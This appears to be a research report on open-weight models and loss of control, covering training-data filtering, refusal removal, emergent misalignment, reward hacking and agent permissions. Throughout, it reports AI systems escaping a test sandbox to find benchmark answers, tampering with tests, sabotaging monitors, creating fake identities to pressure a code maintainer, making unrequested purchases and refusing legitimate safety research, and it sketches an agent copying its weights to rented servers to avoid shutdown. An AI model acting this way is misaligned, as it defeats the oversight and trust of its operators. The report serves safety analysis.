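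Filtering the training data works better. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used a list of keywords to filter out documents about biology that could contribute to weapons. In one version, a small AI classifier also checked some of the documents the list had flagged. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

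The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those defences, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

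An attack that costs ten times as much may still be cheap. The researchers' own attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the filtering study, note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether having to collect the right training text would delay an attacker for long. They also cite a test in which filtering did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so its effectiveness may depend on how a developer does the filtering.

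Another weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still answer a question well when given a passage containing the answer, as O'Brien and colleagues found. Adding a defence that scrambles the model's processing of harmful subjects stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The researchers also trained models on false information about dangerous biology, hoping to make it harder to teach them the correct information later. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents often increased the filtered models' scores on the questions.

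Moonshot applied a similar idea to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%.

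The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, which fell from about 57 percentage points to almost 48. According to Moonshot, the released model also scored lower than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open rival that scored 85.7%, so anyone who wanted a model better at hacking could download that one instead. On this evidence, Moonshot kept its promise not to extend what freely available models can do, without making its own model weak at hacking.

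The effect may be modest because K3.1 Pro is K3 with additional training, and removing material from the later training would not remove what K3 had already learned. A more general explanation is that much of hacking consists of reading code, finding mistakes and trying things until one works, all of which a model learns from ordinary programming. The scores are also for the model as Moonshot built it, so they don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points.

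### What refusals have to do with control

The first premise of the argument about open weights, that anyone who holds them can remove the safeguards, is therefore true for filters and refusals and mostly true for the sturdier alternatives. But removing safeguards does not necessarily make a model harder to control. Refusal training teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests, while control depends on whether the model stops when told to, reports honestly what it has done and stays within its task. A model without safeguards might explain how to make a bomb to anyone who asks and still shut down when its operator tells it to.

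Researchers measure these dispositions with separate tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests whether seven models comply with a shutdown request while working on three sets of software-engineering tasks. The test would count an agent as fully compliant even if it manipulated its operator into never making the request. It also covers only goals that the agent received as part of its task, not goals it may have picked up in training.

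*No More, No Less* (2026) tests whether command-line agents do what the user asked and nothing else. The agents come across both hints that help with the task and instructions unrelated to it. Capability was only weakly related to staying on task. GPT-5.5 was the most capable agent but did comparatively poorly at staying on task, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost as well for staying on task as for capability.

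Refusals can even hinder efforts to control AI systems. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests of whether AI models would sabotage research. An AI grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers judged them all to be false alarms. However, two Anthropic models frequently refused to help, and how often they refused depended partly on whether the research concerned safety. Versions of these models that didn't refuse might have been more useful to people working to keep AI systems under control.

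Refusals may also restrain agents poorly even while they are still in place. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models that could only write text with models that could also use tools. The text-only models never broke the rules of the task, but violation rates rose as high as 85% with tools. In some runs, a model wrote a refusal while carrying out the forbidden action. If this result holds generally, removing refusals takes less protection away from an agent than from a chatbot, because the agent had less to begin with.

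Few studies have looked at whether removing refusals makes a model worse in these other respects. The closest is *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), in which an independent researcher tested whether abliteration has side effects. Fafuła used one model from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, each in its original form and in an abliterated form. The same maker produced both abliterated forms. All four versions received identical briefings and had to predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. They made 21,600 decisions in total. The originals never refused in their 10,800, so any difference between an original and its abliterated form had to be a side effect.

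The stripped models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words of doubt when they had to argue against their own decision, though Fafuła chose which words to count only after the runs. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. None of the versions had any skill at picking shares, so the differences reflect inclination rather than better judgement.

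This is evidence that removing refusals can change unrelated behaviour, but optimism about shares is very different from resisting shutdown. The finding about doubt is more relevant to control, because people who oversee an agent rely partly on its own reports to decide when to step in, and an agent that seldom expresses doubt gives them fewer reasons to do so. The opposite changes in confidence show that the direction of such side effects is hard to predict.

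Other studies of stripped models concern hacking. *Abliterated, but Better?* (2026) compares original and stripped models as security agents and reviews earlier work. It describes a study by David and Gervais as the closest to its own. That study examined 1,500 records of agents doing security work and 800 of agents doing other tasks, and found that removing refusals greatly improved performance in some model families and lowered it in others. These results matter for loss of control because an agent that no longer refuses to hack is more able to break into other machines, though they don't show whether it would do so unasked.

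Comparisons between different models cannot isolate the effect of removing refusals either. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models ranked worst in a new comparison of how leading models behave as autonomous agents, but the developers of those models may simply have put less work into safety. Researchers would have to run tests like *ShutdownMod* on the same model before and after removing its refusals. No published study seems to have done this.

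So far, the clearest link between removing refusals and losing control involves the operator's instructions. If someone orders an agent to copy itself to other machines, or to disable the program that monitors it, a model with working refusals may decline, while one without them will probably try. Removing refusals therefore adds cases that begin as misuse and end as loss of control. Its effect is less certain on cases in which an agent goes off course without being told to.

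Kimi K3 illustrates the second possibility. In August 2026 it drew scrutiny for escaping its closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The model was pursuing a better score, and training it to refuse harmful requests would not obviously have prevented this. Removing refusals by fine-tuning on harmful examples may do more damage than editing the weights directly, because fine-tuning can shift a model's tendencies well beyond the subject of the examples.

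### Filtering out the abilities behind an escape

Because trained behaviour is so easy to remove, a developer might instead filter the training data so that a model never learns the abilities it would need to escape control. Casper and colleagues' review of the evidence suggests that this would be difficult. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science or engineering, such as the biology behind weapons. It has not had lasting effects on simple inclinations, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive and defensive hacking.

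Most of the abilities an agent would need to escape control are of this last sort. It would have to write code, manage servers, plan over many steps and recover from its own mistakes, all of which customers want from a coding agent. Few people would miss detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but a model that couldn't administer a server would lose much of its market. This may explain Moonshot's figures. The company cut material about attacks but kept the programming ability it advertises, and the model it released still solved 81% of its hacking tasks.

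A developer could try filtering out a narrower set of texts, such as those about how particular monitoring systems work or how people have evaded them. Most users would not notice the loss. But a filtered model can still use information it is given, and an agent with internet access can find that information itself. O'Brien and colleagues partly discount this problem for misuse, because a person who can find dangerous information through a search tool hardly needs the model. Their reasoning doesn't apply to loss of control, where the danger is what the agent can do with the information on its own.

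Ignorance might still slow such an agent down. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of language models, though they know of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, filtering out knowledge of monitoring systems could give an operator who is watching the agent more time to notice a problem.

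## How fine-tuning changes a model's inclinations and abilities

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends to. A company that trains an open-weight model to operate its software may never check whether the model's other behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning can also give a model abilities it lacked when its developer tested it.

A developer's propensity tests cover the released weights, not versions that other people later train from them. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, often in several countries. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) adds that organisations may reuse someone else's fine-tuned version without repeating the original safety training. The last user may have read the original developer's test results without knowing how others later changed the model.

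Retesting every fine-tuned version of a model would be expensive. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) argued that cheaper fine-tuning would multiply the number of capable models that need testing. A thorough test can take outside experts a long time, and it is hard to require such testing from scattered developers, some of them anonymous.

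### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues presented early evidence that ordinary training data can weaken refusals. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after the training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to grade the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers graded 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect.

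Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca fine-tuning data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate only from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 lowered it no further. Qi and colleagues suggested that a model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or that training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that other researchers have since found that fine-tuning also weakens safety training in several families of open-weight models.

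Agents show a similar pattern. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) trained three small open-weight models on harmless examples of using websites, then tested them on ordinary web tasks and on a separate set of harmful ones.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
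| GLM-4-9B | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after the training, but only Llama refused fewer of them. The other two refused slightly more, so their increase probably came from becoming better at using websites. Even for Llama, the drop in refusals can explain only about 24 points of the 38-percentage-point rise in completed harmful tasks. The researchers describe the result as misalignment, but much of it looks like an increase in ability, which the models' weak refusals did little to limit.

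Side effects can also be hard to notice. *SoK* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two open-weight models on online comments and then had them write code. The code worked as well as before but contained more security flaws, which an operator who checked only whether it ran would have missed. Training on toxic comments increased the number of flaws by 34%, more than twice the increase from harmless comments.

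### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

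Copies trained on secure code did not behave this way. In the original tests, copies trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes did not either. This suggested that the intent implied by the training examples mattered, as well as the code.

The best-known figure for the effect, about 20% misaligned answers, overstates it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that this figure comes from eight questions that the original researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

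Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open-weight model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then had the trained copies complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while one trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both runs, and three more showed it in one.

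Model size may explain the apparent difference between open-weight and closed models better than openness does, so these results don't show that open-weight models are safer to fine-tune. Both consistently affected models had more than 200 billion parameters. Only one of the other ten was that large, and it showed the effect in one of its two runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports a decline in alignment after insecure-code training in two closed models and two large open-weight ones.

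Other training data complicates the picture. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training. For each behaviour, they calculated

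Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where *r* is the rate before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate after it. Zero means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.5, because the rate has covered half the distance to 100%.

The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes. Qwen's near-perfect result may come from the training method, which added a small set of trainable weights and may have affected a smaller part of this model than of the others. More thorough training might have a larger effect.

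Domingues and colleagues trained copies on the same questions with good answers, and these copies showed almost no change. This is reassuring about fine-tuning on good examples, but it doesn't rule out the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues found.

### Why it happens and how far it goes

One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad examples brings out the malicious ones. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, using a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of separate features. Strengthening one feature, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better.

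*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When the researchers searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features, they found stories of villains and domination. If this account is right, the weights already contain features that can produce a hostile character when a developer publishes them, even if the model behaves well in every test.

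Schreiber and Goldstein attribute emergent misalignment mainly to training for too long. The models usually learned to write insecure code before their other behaviour changed. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Stopping early takes little effort, but an operator has to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop.

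A small amount of good training data may also reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment in a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a quick recovery in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, but noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they made the lengths similar, most of the quick recovery disappeared. They tested only one model, so their result casts doubt on how easy the repair is but doesn't show that it fails.

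Dubiński and colleagues identified a more serious problem with such repairs. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a prompt told it to format its answers as text in a Python program. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern when trained on mixed data. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples could also pass the usual tests and still misbehave when prompts resembled code. Coding agents routinely receive such prompts, so an operator could get a clean result from an ordinary safety test and then use the model in the setting where it misbehaves.

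Most of these experiments measure how a model answers questions. An agent has to act to escape control, and the evidence about actions is thinner and more mixed. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 made-up records of agents using tools. In some records, an agent took a harmful action, such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit then tested the trained models in a scenario where they could leak confidential information.

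| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference, which suggests that an operator can't make such data safe just by deleting them. But Dixit also ran the tests that bear most directly on loss of control, in which a model could undermine its overseers or copy itself elsewhere. Neither the original model nor any of the trained ones did so. The leaking results come from a single prompt, so the exact rates may not hold in other situations.

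### Training by reward

Operators can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. The danger is reward hacking, where the model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model may interfere with the tests that check its program.

Small open-weight models readily learn reward hacking when the scoring has loopholes. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two Qwen3 models ended up hacking 75% to 79% of the time. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the behavior carried over to a separate programming benchmark, where Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. Models differ in how far the behavior spreads. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after training on some exploits, OpenAI's gpt-oss models used new ones more often whether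 or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked.

These experiments don't show how often operators' own training has such loopholes, because the researchers built the loopholes in. Operators also have a commercial reason to close any loopholes in their training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, a correction to the training cut the hacking rate to 16–18%, and the corrected models solved nearly twice as many problems on one programming test.

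A model that cheats on tests may still behave well otherwise. Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking in its training made models more broadly misaligned. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with two families of open-weight models, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss. They told some models about loopholes in the tests, either in the prompt or through thousands of made-up documents.

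The models often learned to hack, but the wider effects were inconsistent. One small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of runs of one test, but its other scores were a few percent. In another test, gpt-oss-20b disrupted the system monitoring it in 18% of runs. The largest gpt-oss model changed little. Wang and colleagues similarly found that reward hacking on real coding tasks did not make models broadly malicious but did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. For loss of control, deception and sabotage matter more than hostile answers to general questions.

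Reward hacking also doesn't prove that a model is pursuing reward in general, since it may only have learned a few tricks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines a reward-seeker as a model that optimises for whatever it believes the grader rewards. It proposes teaching a model that its grader and its users want different things, then seeing whose preferences it follows. This test requires further training, which outsiders can do on an open-weight model without the developer's help.

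Some researchers build misaligned models for study and publish them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released one trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers and to hide that it was doing so. Golechha and colleagues also published their trained models. Such releases let outsiders practise detecting hidden aims. They also make weights with known bad inclinations publicly available, although anyone who wanted a misaligned model could already train one with the published methods.

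### Abilities that appear after release

A released model's abilities may grow for years as training methods and tools improve. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others showing that tools and better surrounding software can add substantial abilities at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

In early 2025, "s1: Simple test-time scaling" (Muennighoff et al.) showed that training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning greatly improved its results in competition mathematics. Since then, people have cited Llama 3.1 405B as a model that anyone could cheaply upgrade in the same way. Meta had released it in July 2024, before OpenAI's o1 popularised models that work through long chains of reasoning before answering. The method may plausibly work on Llama 405B too, but s1 doesn't establish this, since the Qwen model has less than a tenth as many parameters.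 Nvidia did release a reasoning model derived from Llama 405B in April 2025, after compressing the original and training it on far more data than s1 used.

The results from Hahm and colleagues show the same thing on a smaller scale. Llama-3.1-8B, released alongside the 405B model, at first completed only 2% of the ordinary web tasks. After training on public examples, it completed 22%. A developer who tested the original would have correctly concluded that it was almost useless as a web agent, but that conclusion would have been wrong for a version that a small research team could produce a year later.

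The cost of such improvements has also fallen. Chan and colleagues describe a method that cuts the number of parameters people need to train in a large model by a factor of about 10,000, apparently with little loss in performance. They also discuss combining separately trained models, so that one group can teach a language to one model and another group can teach a task to a different one. No single group then has to pay for all the training, and perhaps none will think to test for the combined ability.

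Further training may do little for a model that lacks the underlying knowledge. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the s1 result probably depended on knowledge that Qwen already had. Chan and colleagues also note a dispute over whether training a small model on a larger one's answers improves its abilities or only makes its answers look better. And a large gain in one narrow skill does not give an agent everything it needs to escape control.

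A test at release shows at most what people can do with a model using the methods available at the time. When OpenAI tested versions of gpt-oss that it had fine-tuned for harm, it covered the methods it knew about. A developer can allow for later methods by requiring the model to fall well short of a dangerous level of ability, but nobody knows how wide that margin should be for a model that may stay in use for years. The developer of a closed model faces the same uncertainty at release, but it can retest the model whenever methods improve and restrict access if the results are bad.

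### Closed models, ordinary fine-tuning and repairs

Companies also sell fine-tuning for closed models. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon among the companies that offered it or had announced plans to. It argued that these services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, and that policymakers should pay more attention to how people use models than to whether the weights are public. The evidence supports much of this. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more of its refusals than Llama did, and researchers discovered emergent misalignment in a closed model. After Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash on coding tasks, the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose from 50% to 78%, and its refusals fell from 20% to 3%.

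The provider of a fine-tuning service can inspect the training data, but this is of limited help. In 2023, OpenAI's checks let through all 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. Providers may screen better now, but harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, and screening for harmful examples won't detect it. Providers have a more important advantage in keeping the fine-tuned copy on their own machines, where they can still test it and withdraw it. If a flaw turns up in one customer's model, they can also look for it in others trained the same way.

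Most fine-tuning has little in common with these experiments. Few companies train a model on insecure code or deliberately wrong advice, and models trained on correct examples did not become broadly hostile. Wang and colleagues found that training on data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the model was already slightly misaligned or became somewhat incoherent. For a typical operator, weaker refusals are therefore a greater concern than a malicious model. But even a small data set can have a large effect. In Dixit's experiment, training on about 1,000 harmless records tripled the leaking rate. Fine-tuning that improves a model's abilities can also make it less safe. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) cites several studies in which this happened to models trained to reason without safety examples.

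Further training can also make a model safer. Huang and colleagues lowered a Qwen model's failure rate by fine-tuning it against its worst traits. Some remedies need no training. Hahm and colleagues automatically generated short phrases to place at the start of an agent's answers, which raised refusals of harmful web tasks by an average of 68% and barely affected ordinary work. Open weights let anyone develop and share such improvements, including for models their developers have lost interest in, but careful operators are the most likely to install them.

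## Permissions and tools chosen by whoever runs the model

A language model on its own only produces text. Whether it can delete a database or rent a server depends on the program that connects it to other systems, and on what the operator allows that program to do. In the formula for *p*, the operator's choice of program and permissions largely determines *b*, the chance that a model that has stopped behaving as intended can do serious harm. It also affects *c*, the chance that nobody stops the model in time.

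### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues divide an operator's choices into three parts. One is the deployment context, meaning what a system is for and where it runs. An army might use one system to transliterate old documents and another to select targets, but the first system's mistakes would matter far less. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe harm and could spread before anyone had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. They advise operators to determine whether a context is high-stakes, then look for ways a failure could spread to connected systems. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

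Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let a system affect the world, such as an email account or an internet connection. For each one, the operator should ask whether the task needs it, consider every action it makes possible, and limit it accordingly. For example, a tool for creating cloud accounts could let a system give itself more computing power.

Permissions are authorisations to use affordances. A system may be able to open and read a social media site but lack permission to post. Stix and colleagues recommend least privilege, an established computer security rule that means granting only the permissions a task needs. They also advise weighing the benefit of each permission against the loss of oversight, since a system permitted to run any code can act without anyone's knowledge. They warn that advanced systems may manipulate people into granting more affordances and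 permissions.

One worked example is an agent that summarises and answers email. The proposed set-up includes internet access and permission to delete messages, but the agent needs neither, because the user can supply information and archiving clears an inbox just as well. Access to the user's files is riskier than it looks, because the agent could attach any of them to a message. The user can limit the agent to one folder or approve each message before it is sent.

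Stix and colleagues prefer these measures because an operator can take away a tool without first settling which abilities and inclinations would let a system escape control, or how much of each would be dangerous. Researchers disagree about both questions, and even about whether the system would have to be able to copy itself.

The approach has limits, some of which Stix and colleagues acknowledge. They expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen restrictions, because restrictions make agents less useful. More advanced systems may also find ways around them. The email example in their paper leaves out attacks by outsiders, such as messages written to trick the agent. With a downloaded model, the operator decides whether to apply the framework, and the developer cannot require it.

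Whoever runs the model also has to enforce its permissions with software outside the model, rather than rely on the model to follow instructions. OpenAI's agent Operator made its unrequested purchase even though OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent first. A payment system that required the user's click would have prevented the purchase whatever the model did. Outside enforcement matters more for open-weight models, because retraining can weaken any limit that depends on the model's own behaviour.

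### A coding agent with growing permissions

Suppose a company that sells accounting software runs an open-weight coding agent on its own server. The deployment context stays the same throughout this example. The agent works on a commercial product that holds customers' financial records, which is a serious use, but less serious than working on software that controls a power grid.

At first the agent can only read the company's repository (the shared store of its program code) and send suggestions to the staff. It may give bad advice or overlook a security flaw, but a programmer has to act on the advice before it does any damage. The main danger is a leak, because repositories sometimes contain passwords, and an agent that can also reach the internet could send them to an outsider. The company can remove the passwords and block the connection without much effect on the agent's work.

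The company then lets the agent merge its own changes into the version that customers use. A bad change may now corrupt customers' records before anyone has reviewed the code. The agent could also alter the tests that check its work, or the code that logs its actions, if these are in the same repository. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but they can't take back data that has leaked. Under least privilege, the agent would only propose changes, and the software would block any merge that a person hadn't approved.

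This works only if the person who approves the changes resists pressure. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that August. During a hacking test, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, apparently without being told to deceive anyone. To attempt this, it needed only the ability to open accounts and post messages, not permission to merge code. Stix and colleagues' warning about manipulation therefore applies to current systems.

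Finally, the company gives the agent the credentials for its cloud account and a budget of $10,000 a month, to use without human approval. An ordinary fault could now waste the money or delete the product along with its backups. An agent trying to avoid shutdown could rent a server, copy its weights there and keep running after the company had shut down the original. Malicious code in the product might have made something similar possible at the previous stage, but cloud credentials make it much easier. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the framework, says that systems could gain dangerous levels of access either because people grant it or by exploiting weaknesses to extend the access they have. This agent could extend its access by using the credentials the company granted it to create new ones.

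The company could prevent most of this with credentials that work for only one kind of server and cannot create accounts or access backups. A spending cap enforced by the cloud provider would also limit how long any copies could run on rented servers, unless the agent found money or machines elsewhere.

### What open weights add

People who use closed models grant broad permissions too. *MATRA* (2026) describes a developer who runs a small online booking service and uses the agent program OpenClaw, powered by Anthropic's Claude, on a personal computer. The agent can query the live customer database and read the file containing the database password, and nothing isolates it from the rest of the computer. The scenario is hypothetical but follows OpenClaw's default settings. Replacing Claude with an open-weight model would give the agent no new permissions, because the developer grants them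 either way.

The operator always decides the task, which tools and credentials the agent gets, and whether a person has to approve its actions. Open weights change what anyone else can do about those decisions. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, notes that a cloud company can still disable a rented machine or restrict its connections, which is rarely possible with a computer in someone's home.

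| What an outside provider can do | Closed model used through its developer | Open-weight model on rented servers | Open-weight model on the operator's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Read requests and answers | Watch traffic and spending | Nothing |
| Limit | Cap use, filter content | Cap spending, restrict connections | Nothing |
| Suspend | Close the account | Shut down the machine | Nothing |
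| Impose conditions | Terms of use | Terms of the rental contract | At most a licence |

These powers differ in how much they protect against loss of control. Monitoring helps only if the provider recognises a problem and acts on it. A provider can see an agent's request to delete a database, but often can't tell whether the user wanted it deleted. Monitoring works better against failures that recur across many customers, but a provider can miss those too, as happened when Anthropic was late to discover that its own models had internet access.

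Limits on use slow an agent down. This could matter a great deal if the agent is trying to spread, because responders gain time, but it makes no difference when a single command can do the damage.

Suspending an account gives the most protection. An agent needs an answer from the model before each step, so an agent that runs on a closed model stops soon after the developer closes the account, unless it can switch to another model. Closing the account doesn't undo any damage, and ordinary programs that the agent has already started will keep running. If the model has open weights, a cloud company can shut down copies on its own machines but not copies elsewhere. Someone also has to work out whose machine a copy is running on. SentinelLABS found more than 175,000 exposed servers running open-weight models, and could not classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of them.

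Terms of use probably offer the least protection. A provider can require human approval for risky actions, but it can't easily check the settings on a customer's computer. A company may comply anyway because it could lose contracts, but a reckless hobbyist may not read the terms.

On this account, open weights raise *c* more than *b*. They probably also raise *b* somewhat, because an operator whose plans would break a provider's terms has a reason to choose a model without a provider.

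### How people set up self-hosted agents

OpenClaw, the best-documented agent program that people run themselves, is open-source and connects a model of the user's choice to messaging apps, email, files and other tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that more than 360,000 users had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026, five months after its first version. The agent can install add-ons made by strangers and change its own code.

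OpenClaw's default settings restrict who can reach the agent but place few limits on what it can do. *Security*, the developers' own guidance, says the agent runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval unless the user changes the setting. The developers call this "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate design choice. Running the agent in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer, is optional. On an ordinary installation, however, only programs on the same computer can connect to the agent's control system, and on most chat apps a stranger needs approval before messaging the agent. OpenClaw's developers describe these restrictions as "conservative defaults", which is fair with regard to outsiders, but the restrictions do little to contain a model that misbehaves on its own.

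*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the OpenClaw agent usually has the same privileges as the person who started it. Because OpenClaw can access its own program files, an attacker could in theory trick it into switching off its own security features. On computers that allow administrator commands without a password, the agent could also change users' passwords.

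Many people also expose their agents to the internet. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations that were reachable from the internet in late March 2026. The causes of this exposure included faulty configuration, installation on cloud servers and deliberate choice. Outsiders could have used known flaws to run their own code on more than 15,000 of the installations, and more than 30,000 had material security risks. These figures are second-hand, and a reachable installation may still require a password, but they show that a program designed for private use on one computer often runs in a much less protected place.

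Some users are careful about what they let an agent access. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts by OpenClaw users, found that users decided what the agent could access when they installed it rather than task by task. One person ran it on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. Another was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools." Users based the risks they described on the access they had granted rather than on harm they had suffered. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts for security concerns and collected 543 suggestions from commenters, including least privilege, isolation and human approval. Good advice is easy to find, but neither study measured how many users follow it, and people who discuss security online are probably more careful than most.

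Many OpenClaw users run closed models, so evidence about open weights has to come from elsewhere. One source is a study of Ollama, a program people use to run open-weight models on their own hardware. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the same computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. In a 293-day scan, SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries. About 48% advertised that their models could call tools, and at least 201 used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards.

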